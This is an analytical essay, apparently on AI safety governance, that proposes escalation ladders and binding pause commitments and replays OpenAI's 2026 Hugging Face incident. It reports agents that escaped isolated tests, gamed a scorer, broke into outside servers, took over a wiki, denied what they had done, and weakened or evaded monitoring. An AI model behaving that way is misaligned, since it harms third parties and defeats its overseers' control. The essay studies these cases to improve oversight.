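| 4. Paused training run and agent work | A new case despite the restrictions, or no fix after 21 days | Duty owner or board member | Starts within 1 hour; board reviews it every 14 days | $10 million a week | The fix works on an isolated copy, and both sign; work resumes at rung 3 |
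| 5. Withdrawal from customers | Serious harm outside the company, or two independent teams find deliberate concealment | Board | Decision within 48 hours, with the pause in force meanwhile | $200 million or more | Outside reviewers accept a new safety case; access returns in stages |

The ladder uses deadlines modeled on the nuclear clock. When a deadline passes on one of the first three rungs, the next rung starts without a meeting. Moving from the fourth rung to the fifth requires a board decision. If the board can't decide, the pause continues, because a pause is easier to reverse than a withdrawal.

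Staff start at the highest rung whose trigger the evidence meets. The two cases that OpenAI described in October 2026 would have led straight to restricted access if they involved the same model, since one of the agents also denied what it had done. Someone who sees an agent copying itself to an outside server should pause it immediately and work out afterwards which rung applies.

AI tripwires should not copy the nuclear rule in the NEI guidance that two simultaneous problems, each justifying an Alert, still add up to only an Alert. With AI agents, a second case makes it more likely that the first was not a fluke, so it should trigger a stronger response.

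Most of the savings come from alarms that need only the cheaper responses. Suppose the trigger fires 20 times in a year. All 20 cases get extra logging, 12 need a retest, four lead to a week of restricted access, and one leads to a two-week pause. The total cost is about $31 million. If the only prepared response were a one-week pause, the same 20 alarms would cost $200 million, and the company would probably stop responding well before the twentieth.

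People may treat the lowest rung of the ladder as the whole response. A developer could log cases for months and believe it was acting, much as NASA kept reviewing O-rings. The deadlines are meant to prevent this, but they work only if staff can't reset them by opening a new investigation.

### When to stand down

Two weeks without further warning signs is a poor criterion for lifting a response, because the response itself may have caused the quiet. A paused agent can't tamper with anything, a restricted agent has fewer chances to tamper, and an agent that has learned to recognise extra logging may wait until the logging ends.

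Counting tasks is better, but it takes more tasks than people expect. If an agent weakens its monitoring once in 50,000 tasks on average and the fix does nothing, the next 50,000 tasks still have a 37 percent chance of passing without another case. The developer would need about 150,000 clean tasks to bring that chance down to 5 percent.

Staff can test the fix faster by putting the model back into the situation that produced the original case and replaying it many times. If the model misbehaved in one of every 20 replays before the fix, and the fix had no effect, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing 60 clean replays in a row. But this result covers only one situation, and a model that can distinguish the replay from real use may behave well only in the test. The testers should therefore vary the details, and the developer should return to normal one step at a time.

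The rule for ending a response should also be written down, because a safety team could keep finding reasons for another week of restrictions, just as managers can keep finding reasons to release the model. The team would then have to show that the model failed a stated test before extending the restrictions.

### Rungs that are hard to reverse

One weak signal is enough to justify extra logging or a retest, because both leave almost nothing to undo. The logs may contain users' private data, however, and someone has to delete them afterwards.

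Restricting access is reversible for the developer but not always for the people affected. A hospital or security team that relies on the agent could lose its help at a bad moment, so customers should know beforehand which functions might disappear and have a way to work without them. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, losing mostly time. Stopping agents halfway through a job is riskier, because they may leave a database half moved or a security repair half installed. Developers could stop agents in two stages, as in the nuclear plant's shutdown. The agents would first stop taking new work and lose their access to sensitive systems, and staff would then bring unfinished jobs to a safe stopping point. If an agent is doing harm, staff should skip the second stage.

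Withdrawal is much harder to reverse. The developer can restore the model in an hour, but customers may have moved to a rival whose model is no safer. Withdrawal should therefore require stronger evidence than a pause, such as actual harm or the same finding from two teams that used different methods. Deleting the model's weights is the only irreversible step, and it would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The ladder should exclude deletion unless the developer concludes that it cannot stop someone from stealing the weights.

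Inaction can be irreversible too. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. A short delay leaves the developer free to publish later or not at all, so a single unexplained case should be enough to postpone publication.

A halt across many developers, which only governments could order, sits above the fifth rung. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examine what that would take in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt, but they acknowledge that few of the tools for enforcing one exist. Governments could start tracking shipments of AI chips with current technology. When they wrote the paper, there were no working prototypes of chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. They advise governments to build these tools in advance,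 since a government that wanted a halt today would have to design the means of enforcing it during the emergency.

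## Making the commitment hold when it becomes costly

A company can promise to stop at almost no cost, but keeping the promise later means losing revenue and letting rivals catch up. By then the company may want to break the promise, and if it wrote the terms itself, it can change them. Economists call this time inconsistency: the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. A graded ladder of responses helps because the milder responses are cheap, but the stronger ones remain expensive.

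### The incentive not to declare

Rewriting a promise attracts attention. Deciding that the evidence doesn't meet the promise's trigger attracts less, and it is easy when the evidence is ambiguous. The incentive to decide this grows with the severity of the promised response.

Take again the invented developer that expects to bear only $2 billion of a possible $50 billion loss. After one alarm, a short delay costs the developer $200 million and saves it about $75 million on average. After two alarms, a halt costs it $5 billion and saves it about $700 million. A purely selfish developer would do neither. With *C*, *p* and *e* as in the cost-loss rule, let *M* be the developer's own share of the loss, *q* the chance that outsiders discover an ignored trigger, and *G* the penalty that follows. The developer responds only if

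*qG* > *C* − *peM*

If outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out that the commitment was broken, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to secure the delay and $8.6 billion to secure the halt. Inspectors can raise the chance of detection (*q*), a law can raise the penalty (*G*), and an agreement under which rivals also stop can lower the cost of complying (*C*).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

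From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic cited the "zone of ambiguity" in its biology results as one reason. It also said that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels. For example, the research organisation RAND describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

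Competition made this worse. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise but defined the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI assessment by Williams and Freund, describes what replaced the old promise. Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Most of the stronger measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The report also covers unreleased models if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort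 to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, based on AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, so it was not simply avoiding the work. But it loosened the rule just as the rule was about to matter, and a 90-day wait before any looser trigger took effect would have prevented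 that.

Later versions have not restored the promise. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The current version, 3.4, includes stricter recommendations for the industry but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

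### The dispute over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments since 2023, led the rewrite. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large financial interest in its success. He says that a lasting voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies, and that the early proposals included escape clauses. In his view, protecting model weights from state-backed thieves within about two years would have required a pause, possibly for years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He thinks either would have been a bad decision for Anthropic, and that the prospect distorted the company's risk assessments, because staff would constantly have had to argue that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough.

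Karnofsky also doubts that one developer pausing alone would work as a warning to others. A developer is likely to believe its models are dangerous well before it can convince anyone else, so if it paused, it would look alarmist and lose investors and recruits to its rivals. He prefers ambitious but achievable targets, such as the ASL-3 standard. He credits that standard with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards).

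Some critics say that Anthropic employees had told them the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that people chose jobs on that understanding. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples. The critics also argue that a promise was never a commitment if the company that made it can cancel it at any time. They object to the competitive argument as well, because a developer is cautious only if it acts cautiously, and one that keeps pace with reckless rivals is no longer the cautious company that the argument was meant to keep in the race.

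Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, since a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise that nobody will keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

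Karnofsky is probably right that the old promise would have failed, but that doesn't show that every promise would. Williams and Freund compare keeping the pause, keeping it with an escape clause, and dropping it. Anthropic could also have promised a short pause, perhaps two weeks, that started automatically when a model met a threshold. That would have been far easier to honour than an open-ended halt.

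### A threshold declared in a prospectus

If severe consequences discourage a company from declaring a threshold met, milder ones should make it more willing. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research offers a rough test, because meeting it now commits the company mainly to pursuing its Roadmap goals. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

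The company had been more cautious in August, when its public Risk Report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

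The declaration fits Karnofsky's account, since Anthropic acted on a forecast once declaring required little sacrifice. But this is only one case, and Anthropic's models had improved a lot since February. The filing may also have mattered, because US law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. Anthropic was more candid in each draft. In the October 26 version, it warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so potential investors may have received a clearer warning than the public did.

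A declaration that demands little of a company may be honest without making anyone much safer. The Roadmap goals do seem to lead to some work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. But the company doesn't have to stop anything if it misses a goal.

### The six-week delay

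*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

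The delay was voluntary caution rather than a tripwire, because no published condition required it. Outsiders therefore can't predict when Anthropic would delay again. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training in the meantime. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators working inside the company could determine whether the pause was real.

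The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure also leaves out any benefit from better security or alignment, the delay's stated purpose.

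Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The same forecasters expect this to have a larger effect. They estimate that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Their model has very wide uncertainty, but the comparison suggests that a small rule applied to every new model could achieve more than one large gesture. Such a rule would also be easier to check.

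### Prompt corrective action and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have faced the same temptation not to declare. During the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, partly because closing them would have cost more than the insurance fund held. Owners with nothing left to lose took bigger risks, and the eventual clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

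In 1991 Congress passed a law that limited bank supervisors' freedom to delay action. Its "prompt corrective action" system sorts banks by capital, roughly the owners' money available to absorb losses. Under current rules, a bank with total capital below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and dividends. Below 6 percent, supervisors must take stronger steps, such as making the bank raise capital or merge. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of total assets, supervisors must normally put it under outside control within 90 days or document why another course would be better.

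The law made the response binding but tied it to a bank's capital level, which often lags behind the bank's actual condition. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 financial crisis. Many banks were already in serious trouble by the time their capital fell below the threshold.

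Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023 without crossing the capital threshold. At the end of 2022, one category of its bonds had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as its total equity, but the rules didn't require the bank to subtract those losses from its capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

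The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had known about many of the bank's problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement but had not delivered it when the bank failed. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion.

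The supervisors saw much of the danger, but their findings did not trigger a mandatory response. Only the capital ratios could do that, and they did not reflect the danger. An AI regime could avoid this problem by attaching deadlines to inspectors' findings as well as to test scores. For instance, a developer that had not fixed a serious security finding within 60 days would have to stop training larger models until it did. Inspectors might then hesitate to call a finding serious, so the first response should be modest.

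### What the law requires of AI developers

The laws on safety frameworks and incident reports in California, New York and the European Union differ in their deadlines, penalties and reach.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
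| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Unreleased models | Frameworks must cover risks from internal use, and developers send the state summaries of their assessments | Broadly similar to California | The code covers development, but the AI Act exempts some research and testing before release |

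For the invented developer, a $1 million fine is trivial compared with the cost of even a short delay. The European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover. If the company had an even chance of getting caught, a fine that size would be enough to justify the delay, but not the halt.

These laws also leave developers a lot of freedom over what to promise. California can punish a company for breaking its framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully withdraw a promise before having to keep it. The European code goes further, because its signatories agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The developer still makes that judgment, although the European Commission can challenge it.

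European law has a gap for unreleased models. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think the research exemption covers tests in which agents escaped and attacked other systems. If they are right, a developer's duties could be weakest during the tests most likely to reveal a problem.

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's law would probably not have required a report, because it covers incidents involving physical injury, catastrophic risk or a model's deception of its own developer,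 and any report would have gone to California. Reporting deadlines also generally start when a developer discovers an incident, so they don't apply to a breach it hasn't noticed. Under a better rule, a developer that discovered its agents had entered a system without permission would have to tell the system's owner within a day or two, however small the harm.

### A withdrawal with no published trigger

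Governments can make an unwilling company stop. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

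The withdrawal held because Anthropic had no power to rewrite the rule. But the government had not published a condition that triggered it, so other developers couldn't tell what to avoid, and the public couldn't judge whether officials had acted on a danger or for some other reason. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Acting without a published condition may prevent harm in a particular case, but it gives developers little reason to report evidence against themselves.

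Amodei has since proposed that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training or use, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland is probably right, but officials could still publish the condition they applied, any evidence safe to disclose and the rule for lifting the block. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

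### Ways to bind a developer

Outside review mainly raises the chance that someone notices an ignored trigger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares evaluators embedded in AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Embedded evaluators are useful partly because companies break commitments by accident. In August Anthropic disclosed that an internal setting had switched off its biological-weapons classifiers for about 50,000 outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. These classifiers were among the safeguards Anthropic had promised to maintain whatever its rivals did. According to 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, the setting affected about 133 million exchanges, and normal monitoring missed the problem because the setting also turned off logging. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

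Reviewers need to be able to publish what they find. Anthropic could veto publication of the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. A regulator with the full evidence and the power to act would solve part of the problem, as long as it used that power promptly.

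Liability puts more money at stake without requiring officials to predict every danger. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees but argues that liability is not enough on its own. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less when the possible harm far exceeds its assets.

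Money paid in advance avoids part of that problem. US coal companies must post a bond before they start surface mining, and get it back only after they restore the land. An AI developer could deposit money with an independent body and lose the deposit if it released a model in breach of its published trigger. The body would need the power to decide whether a breach had occurred, or the developer would have another reason to dispute the evidence.

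Reputation is a weaker tool. Critics condemned Anthropic for dropping the pause, but its quarterly revenue then rose from $4.73 billion to more than $11.5 billion, according to preliminary figures that 吕 reports. Customers may not have known about the change or may not have cared. Reputation probably matters more to staff and potential recruits. Amodei says that once a few recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. Such pressure may encourage affordable practices, but it is unlikely to make a company accept a ruinous one.

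Agreements that bind a developer only if its rivals also commit address the competitive disadvantage of stopping more directly. A developer could promise to pause for 30 days after a certain finding if its main competitors made the same promise. Similarly, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which reduced the advantage of refusing to join. AI companies would need government help, since competition law may limit what rivals can agree among themselves, and they would have to let outsiders verify their pauses. Chinese developers would also have to join eventually, or the others would have a strong reason to leave.

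None of these methods would secure a long pause by itself. Outside inspectors and a fine linked to turnover might be enough for a short one, but for anything much longer, governments would probably have to bind several companies at once.

### When disasters led to treaties

Some people expect an AI warning shot to produce that kind of agreement. Past disasters have had very different results.

| Event | International result | What helped or hindered |
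|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No new treaty | The damage stayed within the United States |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries had just signed a framework treaty, and industry was developing substitutes |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, its source was clear, and a trusted agency already existed |
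| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | A nonbinding action plan | The Chernobyl conventions were already in force |
| COVID-19 pandemic | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States | Governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines |

These are a few famous cases, so they can't show which condition matters most. But shock alone was not enough. COVID-19 killed millions, and governments still took more than three years to negotiate an agreement with no direct power of enforcement. Three Mile Island did lead the US nuclear industry to create its own inspection body, which became a model for an international one after Chernobyl.

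AI lacks several things that helped after Chernobyl. It may be hard to establish whether a model, its user or the company running it caused a failure. No international body has both the technical expertise and the standing with governments that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 1986. The United States and China also see AI as a source of national power, which makes each reluctant to accept limits that the other might evade.

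A duty to notify is a more realistic starting point than a shared halt. Swedish nuclear workers detected Chernobyl's fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had acknowledged the accident. One of the two conventions that followed requires countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on notification and emergency assistance in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had something to build on.

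The Medicare breach was far less serious, but it also crossed a border and left the affected government uninformed for months. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. Governments could draft a broader notification agreement now, specifying which incidents it covers, whom a country must tell and within how many hours. They would then have a text ready if a serious incident made them willing to sign.

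## Testing a tripwire regime on the Hugging Face incident

Serious alarms are rare, so a tripwire regime can seem complete for years before anyone finds out whether it works. Each part can also pass its own checks while the regime as a whole fails. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had monitoring tools, on-call responders, an incident response plan and a test environment it had checked for security. In July its AI agents still attacked another company, and OpenAI did not find out for a week.

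A developer can test its regime before an emergency in three ways:

- **Replay a past case.** Staff take the evidence in the order it arrived and ask what the regime would have required at each step. This is cheap, but the people doing it usually know how the case ended.
- **Run an unannounced drill.** Staff receive a realistic false alarm and don't know that it is a test. A drill tests people as well as rules, but only in a situation that someone thought of.
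- **Audit the records.** A reviewer samples real alarms to find out what staff normally do. The reviewer can't see anything that staff failed to write down.

### The incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unofficial message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Between July 11 and July 13,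 agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The independent investigators, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at the company, but almost all the agent transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact nonpublic information, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Nobody outside the company has published a check of its account of May and June, when a response would have done the most good. Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the independent investigation "terrifying" in *The report into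 OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

### The warnings in order

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI has not said | OpenAI has not said, but testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool's alert about suspicious network activity | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym test were causing it and using a message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
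| July 4–5 | An internal service failed, and monitoring raised an alert | Incident responders | An intruder had administrator-level control of the service | Rebuilt the service, withdrew the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access and later attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | No reading | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, including OpenAI | An attack by an unknown party | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
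| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's responders | A problem with ExploitGym, unconnected to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20–21 | Evidence held by the two companies matched | Both companies | One incident, caused by OpenAI's agents | OpenAI informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

The June 27 alert was easy to dismiss because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so activity resembling an attack was expected. Egypt's yearly exercises gave a similarly harmless explanation for the troops near the Suez Canal. But the responders also knew that the agents were communicating outside the rules of the test. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons for letting the test continue, so outsiders can't tell whether the responders thought the behaviour was harmless or thought it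 could wait.

On July 5 staff quickly addressed a narrower problem by repairing the service, and the next day they reported a flaw to the company that makes the software. By then, two groups of employees had come across the message board, but OpenAI says neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the response. They were in much the same position as the duty officer at Pearl Harbor who knew about the radar contact but not the submarine.

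Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its July 16 announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face wrote that the model behind the attack was "still not known". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

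The table may be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before the attack. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the company's models on time. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to disclose an earlier incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. In a September letter to Sam Altman, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the agents' campaign was larger than OpenAI had disclosed, and reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

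OpenAI described its failure in two ways on the same day. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". OpenAI does not claim in either document that an earlier response would have prevented the attack, although The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, suggests it. A replay can help us judge whether an earlier response would have prevented the attack.

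### Replaying the warnings

Suppose OpenAI had written a trigger that fired whenever an agent broke the rules of its test by reaching the internet or exchanging information with agents on other tasks. Staff would enter every case in an anomaly log, and one named owner would have to meet the deadlines in the escalation rule. The responses and their invented prices would come from the ladder for agents that weaken their monitoring, where restrictions cost $2 million a week and a retest costs $200,000.

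| Signal | Required response | Deadline | Invented cost | Would it have prevented the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May observation | Log the cases and restrict the agents until a fix passes a retest | Restrictions within 4 hours, fix within 21 days | $6.2 million | Probably |
| June 27 alert | Stop the test unless the owner can show that the alert is false; restart only after a retest | 30 minutes to stop, 10 days for the retest | $3.1 million | Perhaps |
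| July 5 alert | Keep testing paused until the fix passes a retest and two people sign | 10 days for the retest | $3.1 million | Probably |
| No alert, July 8–10 | Do not run tests with safeguards off unless monitors cover them | Before testing starts | About a fifth of the computing being monitored | Probably |
| July 16 announcement | Check whether the developer's own agents could be responsible | 24 hours | $20,000 | No, it came too late |
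| July 19 alert | Stop the test unless the owner can show that the alert is false | 30 minutes | Little, since the tests stopped that day anyway | No, but it could have limited later damage |

OpenAI's best chance to act came in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The team saw more than one case of forbidden internet access, so the tripwire regime would have started with restrictions and required a fix by mid-June. Acting then might also have changed the model itself. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a research model trained while the first board and the internet access were available. Training had sometimes rewarded that model for going outside its limits, and repairing a service in July could not undo what the model had learned.

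How staff restart testing matters more than the repair. OpenAI put a fix in place within two days of the July 5 alert, but agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. If staff had first run the same agents for several days on a copy with no connection to the outside world, they would probably have found that the fix didn't work. The June 27 alert gets only a "perhaps" because stopping one test would have achieved little if staff had started another the following week without checking.

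The responses in May, June and early July all rely on a realistic retest, so a developer whose retest was too easy could have passed the same faulty fix three times. If each response had a 60 percent chance of preventing the attack, the chance that at least one would succeed would therefore be lower than the 94 percent expected if they were independent.

From July 8 there was no alert to respond to, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning, did not cover these tests. OpenAI has run its own replay and says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI also says it used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, and it doesn't specify whether the monitors in the replay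 included those improvements. A fairer test would freeze the monitors and run them on an incident that nobody had used to improve them. The German wiki incident might be suitable, if the investigators had not already learned from it.

The last two signals came too late to help Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still have used them. A company that runs hacking tests and then reads about an AI-driven attack by an unknown model has a good reason to check its own logs. If OpenAI had done so on July 16, it might have recognised its agents three or four days sooner. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A rule to stop tests within 30 minutes of an alert would have stopped them by 12:33.

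### Testing the replay

OpenAI has not published how many alerts like the one on June 27 led to no incident, so nobody can say how foolish the decision to continue was. Other counts give a rough idea of how common the behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading developers' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users did not want. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, and that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes. Few of these cases seem to have led to anything as large as the Hugging Face attack. But the lists include only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so they don't show what share of alerts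 are harmless.

The cost-loss rule can at least show how many false alarms would be tolerable. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, which cost $20 million at the ladder's price of $10 million a week. A full response to the June alert costs $3.1 million, so it would pay for itself if about one such alert in six led to an incident like this one and the response always prevented it. That is a demanding condition. Restricting the agents for two days while the owner investigates costs only about $570,000, and would be worthwhile if one alert in 35 were real. These figures count only OpenAI's losses from the pause, not Hugging Face's losses. They support a short stop to the test on June 27, and a longer one only if the investigation found more.

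Hindsight bias could make the trigger look more obvious than it was. A rule written in August might mention message boards, which nobody could fairly be expected to have thought of in April. The trigger in the replay requires much less foresight, because OpenAI had already decided that many tests should have no internet access and that most agents should work separately. It could have written a trigger for the failure of each control without predicting what agents would do next. A developer can decide, for each of its controls, what staff must do if they discover it has failed.

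The wording would still have needed care. OpenAI found that in one training run the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. A log that only counted cases would have shown nothing unusual, so staff would have had to record how serious each one was.

Having people who don't know the outcome do the replay would be a better check on hindsight. An organiser could disguise the June alert, mix it with 20 real alerts that came to nothing, and ask experienced responders from another company which of the 21 tests they would stop. The trigger would be useful if they stopped the June test and only a few others. If they stopped all 21, the regime would catch the attack only by stopping nearly every test that raised an alert.

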